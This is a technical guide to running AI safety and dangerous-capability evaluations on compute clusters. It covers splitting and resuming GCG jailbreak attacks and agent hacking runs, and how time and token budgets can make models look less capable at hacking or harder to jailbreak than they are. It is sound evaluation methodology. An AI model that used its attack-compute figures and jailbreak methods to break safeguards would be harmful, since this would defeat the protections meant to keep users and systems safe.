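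Suppose that requests with context take twice as long as the others. The whole attack then needs 198 node-hours, a quarter more than the 158 that a pilot on short requests would suggest. If the harness takes the requests in order, one of the seven jobs may consist entirely of slow ones. Its 57 requests would take 45 hours and the job would hit the 24-hour limit with about half of them done. Shuffling the requests before dividing them spreads the slow ones evenly. A team that wants every job to finish even in the worst case can limit the number of requests per job, $n$, using the slowest time in the pilot, $t_{\max}$:

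$$n \le \frac{J - s}{t_{\max}}$$

Here that gives 30 requests per job and 14 jobs. The average time is enough to check the allocation and the deadline, but checking the job limit requires the time of the slowest item.

HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) sets aside 80 of its text requests for development and forbids tuning an attack on the rest. A team that might change the attack after seeing the pilot results should therefore run the pilot on those 80.

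Clusters often have a separate queue for quick trials. Aalto Scientific Computing has one for its Triton cluster with a limit of around 15 minutes, which is enough to load the large model and run about 260 steps. But the queue doesn't always include the most advanced GPUs, so a team can use it to find errors but may have to time the evaluation in the ordinary queue.

### Dividing the work into jobs

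A Slurm user can submit many similar jobs with one command, as a job array. Each job gets a number, which the script uses to choose its batch of requests. The user can also cap how many jobs run at once, for example at four out of 100. According to Isambard's *Slurm* guide, this cap keeps a large array from taking over the queue.

On Isambard, the scheduler sets aside node-hours for every queued or running job based on the time requested, and returns any unused hours only when the job ends, so the time requested for each job needs some care. Suppose the team has 200 node-hours left and submits the 20 jobs from the table, which take about eight hours each. If the team requests 24 hours per job, the array would need 480 node-hours, and the balance would cover only eight of the jobs. Requesting ten hours per job would use exactly 200 node-hours and leave each job about two hours of slack.

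Short tasks can also run side by side within one job. In the 8-billion-parameter example, one job could reserve a node and start four processes, each with its own GPU and 100 requests. Isambard's *Slurm Job Management* recommends this approach for many similar tasks, because large arrays put extra strain on the scheduler. The script has to wait for all four processes, or the job will end and stop any still running. The four should take about equally long, since the job holds the whole node until the slowest one finishes.

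If only one node is available, the team can chain its jobs so that each starts after the previous one ends and continues its work. Slurm has several rules for when the next job can start. Under "afterok", a job starts only if the previous one completed successfully, so if the scheduler kills a job at its time limit, the rest of the chain never runs. Under "singleton", a job waits until no other job with the same name and user is running, however the last one ended. This suits an evaluation that is expected to run out of time, but a bug that crashes the first job will crash all the others in turn. "Afterok" also works if the program tracks its running time and exits normally before the limit.

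Work that can stop and continue is also well suited to backfilling. A user can give Slurm a minimum and a maximum time, such as one hour and 12 hours. The scheduler may then start the job in a 90-minute gap before someone else's reservation. Even a short gap is useful, because the example job could load the large model and complete two requests in one hour.

The evaluation can also be divided by stage. HarmBench has three stages: producing the attack prompts, getting the model's answers and judging them. Nearly all the computing time goes into the first. The judge fits on one GPU, so running it as a separate job avoids reserving four GPUs for it. A copy of HarmBench's instructions on Ecosyste.ms describes a script that submits either all three stages or only the first to a Slurm cluster.

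Separate stages also let a team reuse results that take a long time to compute. The documentation of eval-learn, a tool for testing ways to stop image generators from producing unwanted content such as nudity, recommends generating attack prompts in one job and sharing them among the jobs that test each technique. Each test job writes to its own folder, so the jobs can't overwrite one another's results. Sharing prompts saves a lot of time, but sharing them among different models or defences turns an adaptive attack into a static test.

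Some attacks can't be divided by request. One version of GCG searches for a single suffix that works on many requests, so every step depends on all of them. A team can still save the attack's progress between steps and continue it in a chain of jobs.

### Saving and resuming

If the program writes each result to disk as it finishes, a crash in the large example loses at most the 24 minutes spent on one request. Saving every 50 steps within a request would limit the loss to less than two and a half minutes. To continue a GCG attack, the program needs the current suffix, the best suffix so far with its score, the number of steps completed and the state of the random number generator, all of which fit in a small file. Without the random state, the attack can still continue, but it will follow a different path from an uninterrupted run, so nobody could reproduce it exactly.

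Mazeika and colleagues rely on the same property in their method for training a model to resist GCG. They keep a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. In each round they take eight, advance each by five steps, train the model on the results and return the attacks to the pool, so an attack may stop and resume many times. Their method changes the model between rounds, which must not happen during an evaluation.

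Manchester's cluster sends a shutdown signal 30 seconds before it kills a job, so the example evaluation could finish its current 2.8-second step and save its state. But a program shouldn't rely on the signal, because a preempted job may get no warning and a power failure gives none. Saving regularly covers all these cases. The program can also compare the time left in the job with the time taken by the slowest request in the pilot, and avoid starting a request that it couldn't finish or save in time.

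Resuming an evaluation can duplicate results. On Isambard, Slurm automatically restarts a job after a hardware fault, under the same job number and from the beginning. If the script appends its results to a file, requests that finished before the fault will be counted twice in the score. To prevent this, the script can label each result with the model, request, attempt number and settings, and skip any work whose label already exists when it starts. It should write each new result to a temporary file and rename the file only when it is complete, so that a crash can't leave a partial result that looks finished. Two jobs running at the same time should never work on the same batch. Users can also turn off automatic restarts, which Isambard's guide recommends when a restart could cause duplicate writes or repeated API calls.

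The settings in the label matter because a chain of jobs may last for weeks. If someone updates the software or changes the answer length halfway through, the results from before and after the change don't belong to the same evaluation.

### What Inspect does after an error

Inspect can do much of this work itself. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, its eval-retry command resumes an interrupted evaluation, keeping the completed samples (each is one attempt at one item) and running only the rest. It writes a new log and leaves the old one in place.

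If the process dies without warning, some completed samples may not have reached the log. Inspect keeps them in a separate database for three days and recovers them automatically on a retry. That is long enough for most queues, but a team that expects a longer wait can recover the log by hand as soon as the job ends. Both methods require the database to be on a disk that remains available after the job ends, and a cluster node's local disk may not be.

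By default, Inspect ends the whole evaluation at the first sample that fails with an error. This is poorly suited to long, unattended jobs, because one faulty tool call in the first hour could end a 24-hour job. Users can instead allow a share of samples to fail, such as 10%, or set Inspect to retry a failed sample a few times.

Retries can bias the score. UK AISI points out that if certain inputs trigger a bug, the samples with those inputs get more chances than the others. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its tries at a task, fails on 40% and crashes on 40%. If a crash counts as a failure, the agent scores 20%. If it gets one retry after a crash, it scores 28% (20% plus 40% × 20%), although the agent is no better. UK AISI therefore recommends comparing the results of retried samples with those of the rest.

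If a sample hangs until the job reaches its time limit, the next job restarts it and it can hang again, in an endless loop. Users can tell Inspect to record such samples as errors and close the evaluation. They can also limit how many samples may be recorded this way, so that a system-wide failure, such as an outage that leaves most samples unfinished, isn't mistaken for a completed run. If the sample hangs because a call to the model never returns, UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* lists a timeout that abandons the call and tries again.

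### Agents with live tools

A long agent attempt is much harder to save than a GCG attack. The conversation is just text, but the agent has also changed files, started programs and perhaps opened connections to other machines. If the next job restores only the text, the agent will continue in a fresh environment as though those changes were still there.

UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes how Inspect can continue an interrupted attempt in a later job. At intervals, Inspect saves the agent's messages, chosen folders from the sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent works) and the history of the sample. On a retry, it builds a fresh sandbox, restores the folders and lets the agent continue. The time between the two jobs doesn't count towards the attempt's time limit. Inspect's built-in agents support this, but a team with its own agent has to add a few lines of code.

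An attempt that needs 30 hours must be split across two jobs on a cluster with a 24-hour job limit. If Inspect saves every 15 minutes, the second job repeats roughly the last 15 minutes of the first. It may have to repeat more, because Inspect saves only between turns and never interrupts a command. If the agent starts a three-hour program, Inspect won't save again until the program ends. By default, Inspect saves every 500,000 tokens, so it would save only twice for an agent that uses 1.2 million tokens in 30 hours.

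When a job ends, its running programs, memory contents and open connections are lost. This matters little for many coding tasks, since the agent can restart its program. It matters more in a test of hacking skill, where an agent may have spent hours gaining access to a practice server and hold that access only through an open connection. After a restart, it would have to break in again. The practice server also loses any changes outside the saved folders. A resumed attempt therefore measures something slightly different from an uninterrupted one, so the team should record which attempts it resumed.

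Some of an agent's actions can make an attempt impossible to resume. Inspect will not restore a saved folder that contains a "setuid" program, which runs with the rights of its owner instead of the person who starts it. This rule protects the machine that restores the folder, but intruders commonly use setuid programs to take control of Linux computers, so a capable agent in a hacking test may well create one.

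Saving can also fail unnoticed. By default, Inspect logs a warning when it can't save and lets the attempt continue. METR warns users of Hawk, its system for running Inspect evaluations, that an incorrect setup may produce no saved states. It advises them to confirm that saving works on a short run before relying on it in one that lasts several days. A good test is to kill the short run and see whether it resumes.

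Another option is to keep the sandbox and the harness on a machine without a job time limit and use the cluster only to run the model. When a cluster job ends, the agent's programs keep running and its connections stay open while the harness waits for the next job to load the model. The harness must keep retrying its calls until that job is ready, and the team needs a machine that can host the sandbox for days. This works badly if the environment changes while the model is offline, for example if connections expire or a simulated defender keeps working.

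Neither method can undo what an agent has done outside the sandbox. If the agent sends an email or places an order after the last save, the restored agent won't know about it and may do it again. For such tasks, a team can replace the outside services with simulated ones inside the sandbox and save their data along with the agent's. Otherwise, the team needs a cluster whose time limit per job is longer than the attempt.

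## What does a time limit on each attempt do to the score?

A time limit usually lowers a model's score on an ability test, because many harnesses count an attempt that runs out of time as a failure. In a test for harmful behaviour, the same limit can make a model look safer than it is. The size of the effect depends on how many attempts reach the limit, how the harness scores them and whether more time would have changed the outcome.

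### Four ways to fail

An attempt can fail in four ways: the model finishes but is wrong, the model gives up, a limit cuts it off while it is still working, or the infrastructure breaks, for example because a server crashes. If the results file records all four as zero, a team can't tell a weak model from a slow one or from a faulty cluster.

An attempt that a limit cuts off is a censored run. The team sees what happened up to the limit but not how the attempt would have ended. If $T$ is the time the model would need to succeed and $C$ is the limit, the team observes $T$ only when $T \le C$. Otherwise it knows only that $T > C$. The score therefore estimates

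$$P(T \le C)$$

which is the chance of success within the limit. In the invented evaluation on practice servers, the attempt stopped at 15 minutes tells the team only that success would have taken longer than that, if it came at all. Statistical methods for censored data use this as a lower bound instead of treating the attempt as a failure.

In *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build efficient benchmarks, the log for one session doesn't show how long the second round of work took. The first round took about 6.4 hours, so the study plots 6.4 hours as a minimum and doesn't estimate the total.

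*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists several signs that a limit cut off an attempt: a timeout error in the log, a running time within about 5% of the limit, or a last message that announces an action the agent never took. Any one of them is enough to label the attempt as timed out. This would include an agent that finishes by itself after 58 minutes of a 60-minute limit, so a team should check such cases by hand. If a timed-out attempt also contains a plain mistake, the guidelines call for both labels.

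The effect of a timeout on the score also depends on the stage at which it happens. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), which tests coding agents in sessions with simulated users, sets separate limits for preparing the environment, doing the work and checking the result. A timeout during preparation or checking counts as an infrastructure error, and one during the work counts as a failed attempt. This rule is sensible, but the working phase includes time spent waiting for the simulated user, so a good attempt can still fail because the simulator is slow.

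*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The analysis kept only attempts that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or an agent timeout. It excluded infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of the original attempts. Excluding them is fair if they occur at random. But if one model's provider fails more often on long attempts, the remaining sample contains too many short ones.

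### Why the scoring rule matters for safety

Suppose a team has an agent attempt a job 100 times, and in each attempt it could also steal passwords from a practice server. It steals them in 10 attempts, finishes without stealing them in 60, and reaches the time limit in the other 30 without having stolen any.

| How the team treats the 30 cut-off attempts | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Counts them as safe | 10 of 100, or 10% |
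| Leaves them out | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| Counts them as harmful | 40 of 100, or 40% |

The first rule gives the lowest possible rate. It is also easy to adopt by accident, because a scorer that searches for stolen passwords will find none in those 30 attempts.

In an ability test with 10 successes, 60 failures and 30 timeouts, the usual rule counts the timeouts as failures and gives a score of 10%, which makes the model look less able than it may be. If the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into servers, the low score also makes the model look safer. When safe behaviour requires the model to act, such as by reporting a security hole, the rule can make the model look less safe than it is, because a model that would have reported the hole a minute later is counted as not reporting it.

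Excluding timed-out attempts from the score assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the attempts that finished. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 everyday digital tasks, with 3,000 seconds for each turn. It discards any attempt that a timeout or technical failure interrupts and retries until one attempt runs to the end. Suppose half of an agent's attempts finish in time and 60% of those succeed, while the slow half would never succeed. The agent's true success rate is 30%, but the score under this rule would be 60%. In a safety test, the same rule would discard the harmful plans that take longest to carry out.

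A scorer should also look at what the agent did before the limit. Terminal-Bench grades the state of the machine when the agent stops, even after a timeout, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out attempts it graded were passes. Those agents had presumably done the work and were still checking it. A harmful act before a timeout also counts as harmful, even though the agent never gave a final answer, and a judge that reads only the final message would miss it.

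Refusals need to be labeled separately from timeouts. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), gives a score of zero when there is no output, whether the agent timed out or refused. That is reasonable for comparing useful agents, but in a test of dangerous abilities the difference matters, because someone might get past a refusal with an attack, while an agent that timed out may only need more time. TasteVal, a test of how well models plan AI experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), treats refusals as missing data. Two models refused one of the eight tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn scored them on the other seven. Rescoring every model on those seven tasks left the two models' results almost unchanged.

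Attacks and static tests can also produce censored runs. A GCG attack that has not succeeded after 500 steps might still succeed within 1,000. If a reasoning model reaches its token limit before it answers, the judge has nothing to grade, and a poorly written script may record the missing answer as a refusal.

### How often agents reach the limit

The recent figures below come from capability tests, so they show how often limits stop agents but not how often limits hide harmful behaviour.

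Agents' Last Exam allows five hours per run. Sun and colleagues found that 3.8% of runs reached that cap, and the share was highest for the hardest tasks. The harness still graded these runs from 0 to 100 on whatever files the agent had produced.

| | Easiest tasks (Near-Term) | Middle group (Full-Spectrum) | Hardest tasks (Last-Exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached five hours | 3.1% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
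| Mean score of those runs | 39.2 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| Mean score of the other runs | 48.6 | 25.9 | 7.0 |

If every stopped run had earned a perfect score, the overall mean would have risen by only three points, from about 33 to 36, but the mean on the hardest tasks would have almost doubled, from about 7 to 13. Runs that had achieved so little in five hours were unlikely to earn perfect scores, but the calculation shows that a time limit could affect scores most on the hardest tasks. In a test of dangerous abilities, those are often the tasks a team most needs to measure.

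The rate of stopped runs also depends on the agent software, and was 5.7% for OpenClaw and 0.3% for OpenHands. Stopped runs with OpenAI's Codex scored 35.1 on average, nearly the same as its other runs, while those with Terminus scored zero. Some agents may save usable work early and others only at the end, but some of these averages may be based on very few stopped runs.

Timeouts are far more common in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 46 long command-line tasks, most with a limit of 90 minutes in practice. The study tested 17 models and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. Of 660 unresolved runs, 518 (79%) ended at the limit with the agent still working. In another 124, the agent stopped by itself, and about 3% were harness errors. However, the models made 782 runs and solved the task in 50, which should leave 732 unresolved, not 660. Depending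 on how the other 72 ended, timeouts made up between 71% and 81% of unresolved runs.

Most of the runs that timed out needed more than a little extra time. Each model's timed-out runs had an average score between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, so most were far from finishing. Frequent timeouts are unsurprising, because Li and colleagues chose the tasks partly by running one model for 90 minutes at a time and adjusting the difficulty until the tasks were challenging. The partial scores also show that in 14 runs the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75, apparently believing that it had finished. More time would not have helped in those runs, because the agents hadn't used all the time they had.

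The best way to measure a time limit's effect on the score is to extend the limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts caused more than half of failures on Terminal-Bench. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. They then gave some agents up to 32 times the standard time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2, but most of that gap disappeared with the longer limit. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Terminus-2 had made both models look much less capable at the standard limit, mainly because it was slower.

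Small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off well below the best models. Most of the agents rarely timed out at the longest limit, so lack of time can't explain the tasks they still failed.

### Slow hardware, long reasoning and weak ability

Large models are more likely to reach a time limit because they generate tokens more slowly. Suppose an agent needs 60,000 tokens to break into a practice server. At the top speeds calculated earlier for a single answer, an 8-billion-parameter model would take just over five minutes and a 70-billion-parameter model almost 12, both within the 15-minute limit. But if the larger model's attempt shares its GPUs with other attempts and each runs at half speed, it would need 23 minutes and fail.

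Running many attempts at once on a shared cluster uses fewer GPU-hours, but it slows each attempt and can push more of them over the time limit. Two teams could therefore get different scores from the same model on the same GPUs just because one ran 50 attempts at once and the other ran five.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports such a difference between two coding models. The time limit stopped 12.6% of a 31-billion-parameter model's runs when the harness added delays to imitate slower serving, and 8.7% on four L4 GPUs with different tasks. It stopped only 0.3% of the runs of a much smaller model, E4B, on a workstation. The hardware differed, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from model size alone. But a speed-up could prevent the limit from stopping at most 0.3% of the small model's runs, compared with about one in eight of the large model's.

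A model can also use up its time on long reasoning. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 research and engineering tasks with limits of two to 12 hours. It sorted all 302 zero-scoring runs, from 11 models, into timeouts, inadequate solutions, broken rules and technical faults. Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, spent nearly all their time thinking. On one task, Kimi K2.6 timed out in all three attempts after two to 11 steps. On four GPU programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in nine of its 12 attempts and scored zero on every task. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.24 on the same tasks, so a safety evaluation using this test would make the larger model look incapable of work that the smaller one could partly do.

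Xu and colleagues saw this pattern only in open-weight models. They attribute it to the length of the reasoning, but a slow provider would make the same reasoning take longer. Token counts help separate these two causes. If a model wrote 100,000 tokens before the limit, at the speed the team expected, its reasoning used up the time. If it wrote only 10,000, the hardware or the provider was probably slow.

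Researchers disagree about whether a timeout is evidence of weak ability. Xu et al. and Li et al. both see managing time as part of the skill they test. Sun et al. exclude timeouts from their analysis of why agents fail, arguing that timeouts reflect the environment and not the agent's reasoning. The answer depends on the purpose of the test. A company that needs a bug fixed within an hour has good reason to count a slow agent as a failure. The case for doing so is much weaker in a safety evaluation, because an attacker may have faster hardware or be willing to wait longer.

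A time limit can be too short even for a correct solution. Terminal-Bench's task writers set their own limits, and some were too tight. While repairing the benchmark more broadly, Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit on four tasks. Their rule is that a known correct solution and its checks should need no more than about two-thirds of the allowed time and memory. A team can apply the same rule on its own cluster by running each task's correct solution before testing any models. If that solution times out, a model's timeout on the task gives no information about its ability.

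### Clock time, working time and tokens

A wall-clock limit is the easiest to plan around, because the cluster's job limit and the reporting deadline are also set in clock time. But it is the worst of the three for comparing models, because the score then depends on hardware speed and time spent in queues as well as the model's ability.

A working-time limit excludes some of the time an agent spends waiting. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) gives agents six hours of working time to build climate models. The harness stops the clock when the provider reports an exhausted quota and gives a reset time, or for up to ten minutes during a brief service failure. It doesn't stop the clock for a rate limit without a reset time. To prevent endless waiting, the benchmark allows at most six hours of credited pauses and 18 hours in total. Slow running still counts against the limit, so a model on an old GPU gets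 less done in its six hours.

TasteVal limits each attempt to 40 hours of busy time on the GPU that runs the experiments, and to 120 hours of elapsed time. The tokens that a model uses to plan its experiments don't count towards the 40 hours, so slow planning doesn't put a model at a disadvantage unless the attempt reaches the 120-hour limit.

A token limit gives a model the same amount of text on any hardware, so two teams can compare their results. But it doesn't cap the time that tools take, models divide text into tokens differently, and some models use up their tokens unproductively. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the Leipzig Benchmark's 100 research-level mathematics questions when it could run code. Without code, it used up its token budget on repeated web searches and solved 68. Stump and colleagues left out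 Grok 4.7 because they couldn't cap its usage, and a single trial run had read more than nine million tokens.

Some harnesses limit the number of steps instead. A step count doesn't depend on hardware speed, but steps vary greatly in length, and an agent's tools affect how many steps it takes. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, adding one tool cut the number of runs that reached the step limit from 1,454 to 285.

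For most safety evaluations, the best choice seems to be a token limit that normally ends an attempt, with a generous wall-clock limit to catch only hung programs and other faults. A team still has to check that the limits work this way, because they can interact in unexpected ways. *AOS-Bench* (2026) allowed 12 hours for the agent's work in one setting, but a separate limit on single requests to the sandbox stopped all 15 of its heaviest runs within five seconds of the four-hour mark. Plotting the running times makes such a problem easy to see, because the stopped runs cluster at the same value.

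### When a limit changes little

Sometimes the limit hardly affects the result. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) tests medical agents in 11,088 combinations of conditions, and 244 of them (2.2%) timed out at 15 minutes. The study reran those 244 with up to two hours each, and only 55 finished. Counting all 55 as failures would change the study's main result, a gap of 43.94 percentage points, by just 0.22 points. The other 189 still didn't finish, so a moderately longer limit would have made little difference.

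This check takes little compute because it repeats only the stopped attempts. It is reassuring about the average, but a team would also want to know whether the 55 came mostly from one model or one type of task. Even a small number could matter in a safety test. If one of the 55 had been an agent completing an attack on a hospital's network, the average would barely have changed, but the team would have learned that the model could do it.

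A budget can also affect the apparent rate of progress. TasteVal measures how much less computing a model needs than a human expert to reach the same result. On this measure, the best models' advantage has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that a different computing budget could change both the individual figures and the doubling time of the first measure. Anyone who forecasts dangerous abilities from such a trend should check whether it holds under more than one budget.

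Teams can avoid timeouts by lowering a model's reasoning effort. Stump and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro below their highest reasoning effort because these models otherwise timed out too often, but ran GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. With one attempt per question, GPT-5.5 solved 44 and the other three solved 15, 13 and 10. GPT-5.5 may well be the best of the four at mathematics, but the comparison also reflects the different settings. When a run still timed out or failed with an error, the team repeated it up to three times and counted it as incorrect if none of the repeats finished.

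Running the model at lower effort is a reasonable way to fit a test into a short job, but it makes any lost score harder to detect. Timeouts appear in the log, so the team can rerun those attempts later with more time. When a model answers wrongly because it had too little time to think, the log doesn't show the cause, and in a test of dangerous abilities the result looks the same as a lack of skill.

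## How far can a small compute budget understate a model's dangers?

A small compute budget can make a model look far worse at hacking than it is, but in some other tests a larger budget hardly changes the score. In its July 2026 post *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models can reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a human about two hours. With 50 million tokens, that rises to about 14 hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models over 600 times the usual budget for a set of medical questions, and scores rose by only 0.3 points.

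### Why a rising curve gives a lower bound

A capability curve plots a model's score against the compute it was allowed to use, usually on a scale where each step multiplies the budget by ten. To draw one, a team can run every attempt up to the largest budget it can afford and note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. If attempt $i$ succeeds after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the score at a budget of $t$ tokens is

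$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts and each term is 1 if the attempt succeeded within $t$ tokens and 0 if it didn't. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget, as long as the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

Suppose the 200 attempts on practice servers produce 30 successes within one million tokens, 40 within two million and 50 within four million. A team that stopped at one million would report a 15% success rate, and one that stopped at four million would report 25%. Neither team would know the rate at eight million. While the success rate is still rising with the token budget, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute.

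### Hacking tests with up to 100 million tokens

UK AISI ran its first large budget study with Irregular, an AI security company, and published it in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Extra budget had rarely helped earlier models, because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Each organisation used some of its own private hacking tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. UK AISI's setup condensed the history of each attempt as it grew, so that the attempt could continue beyond the amount of text a model can read at once.

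Older and newer models both solved more tasks with larger token budgets, and the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, UK AISI describes a model that scores 5% at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At the same pace, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

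A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, however, testing one model on 71 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $3,550. The study had too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the model's effect from that of the agent software.

Folkerts and colleagues at UK AISI used longer tests called cyber ranges, in which an agent must work through a simulated company network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that UK AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A pass-or-fail test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have scored every model zero, and the capability curves would have looked flat. Counting completed steps shows progress that such a test misses.

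UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished this range in six of ten attempts. The institute expects that scores would keep improving with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed. But the simulated networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them, so these results don't show how well it would do against a defended company.

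### How the budget changes the time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete with a given chance of success, where length means the time a human expert would need. UK AISI uses an 80% chance for its main estimates. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A common form of this curve is

$$P(\text{success} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha - \beta \ln h)}}$$

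where $h$ is the human time, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers chosen to fit the results. The time horizon is the value of $h$ at which the probability equals 0.8. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

UK AISI knows that its standard budget of 2.5 million tokens understates what models can do. It keeps the limit so that results are comparable over time, and because without a limit the best models solve too many tasks for their time horizons to be calculated.

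For the July post, the institute also estimated horizons at larger budgets, using a method that accounts for attempts cut off by the token limit. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

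The exact figures are uncertain. In May, only six of the institute's tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Unless the institute has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the test. Experts had also been timed completing only a little over a third of the tasks, so the other human times are estimates.

Still, larger budgets probably lengthen the horizon, because a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, UK AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to complete it. The number of tokens grew in proportion to human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

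UK AISI also gives rough examples: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the fitted trend. Even if token use grew in proportion to task length (a power of 1.0), a 40-hour task would need 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, while the examples imply 1,000 times as many. A team should use its own runs to set a budget.

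High token use doesn't by itself mean that a model is inefficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why compute per task is rising. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may be using more compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. In the first case, an attack that uses 50 million tokens could still be much cheaper than hiring an expert.

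### Mathematics, software and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds outside hacking. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task and 23,880 attempts in total. A model could keep submitting new answers until it used up its tokens or began repeating itself. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right.

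The table shows the average gain in score between the usual budget and the one in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column divides each gain by the base-ten logarithm of the increase in budget to put them all on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase, points |
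|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

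TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points came from a budget increase of only 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. The lower figure corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Raising an already generous budget may therefore add little, but a team that starts at one million tokens could gain much more. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varies widely between models.

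Part of the gain depends on the model learning whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic in hacking, where an intruder can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but less realistic for questions whose answers the user can't check.

UK AISI's claim that newer models gain more from extra compute is strongest for hacking tests. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models' scores rose faster with the budget on hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, but release date made little difference on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports mixed results, with the largest useful budget growing over time but no consistent trend in the gain per token.

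### Measuring attacks by computation

A small budget can also make a model look more resistant to attacks than it is. The attack success rate doesn't show how much work each success took. If one model fails at the first query and another at the tenth, the rate after ten queries is 100% for both, although the second takes about ten times as much work to break.

*Risk Under Pressure*, which measures this work in arithmetic operations, plots it against success in a risk-compute curve. The count includes the operations of any second model that rewrites the prompts. For each limit of $\lambda$ steps, the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, and the horizontal axis shows the average computation per request:

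$$K(\lambda) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{n_r}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of requests, $c_1$ is the number of operations in the first step, $c_2$ the number in the second, and so on. The attack on request $r$ runs for $n_r$ steps and stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit $\lambda$.

The curves show that larger models can be much harder to break with one attack and only slightly harder with another. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version, the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for a gradient-based attack but less than threefold for a prompt-only attack that needs little compute. An attacker can choose the prompt-only attack, so the 20-fold increase is a poor measure of the protection the larger model offers.

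A small budget can even make the wrong model look safer. The study tested a model with 4 billion parameters and a version of it with extra safety training. Against one attack, the ordinary model resisted better at small amounts of computation, but the safety-trained version resisted better at large amounts.

The computation an attack needs also varies by type of harm. Against the safety-trained model, one prompt-only attack needed about five times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on harassment and bullying as on cybercrime. An average over all requests doesn't show this difference. The result comes from one small model and one type of attack, and other models may have different weak spots. The test's 200 requests also cover six categories, an average of about 33 each.

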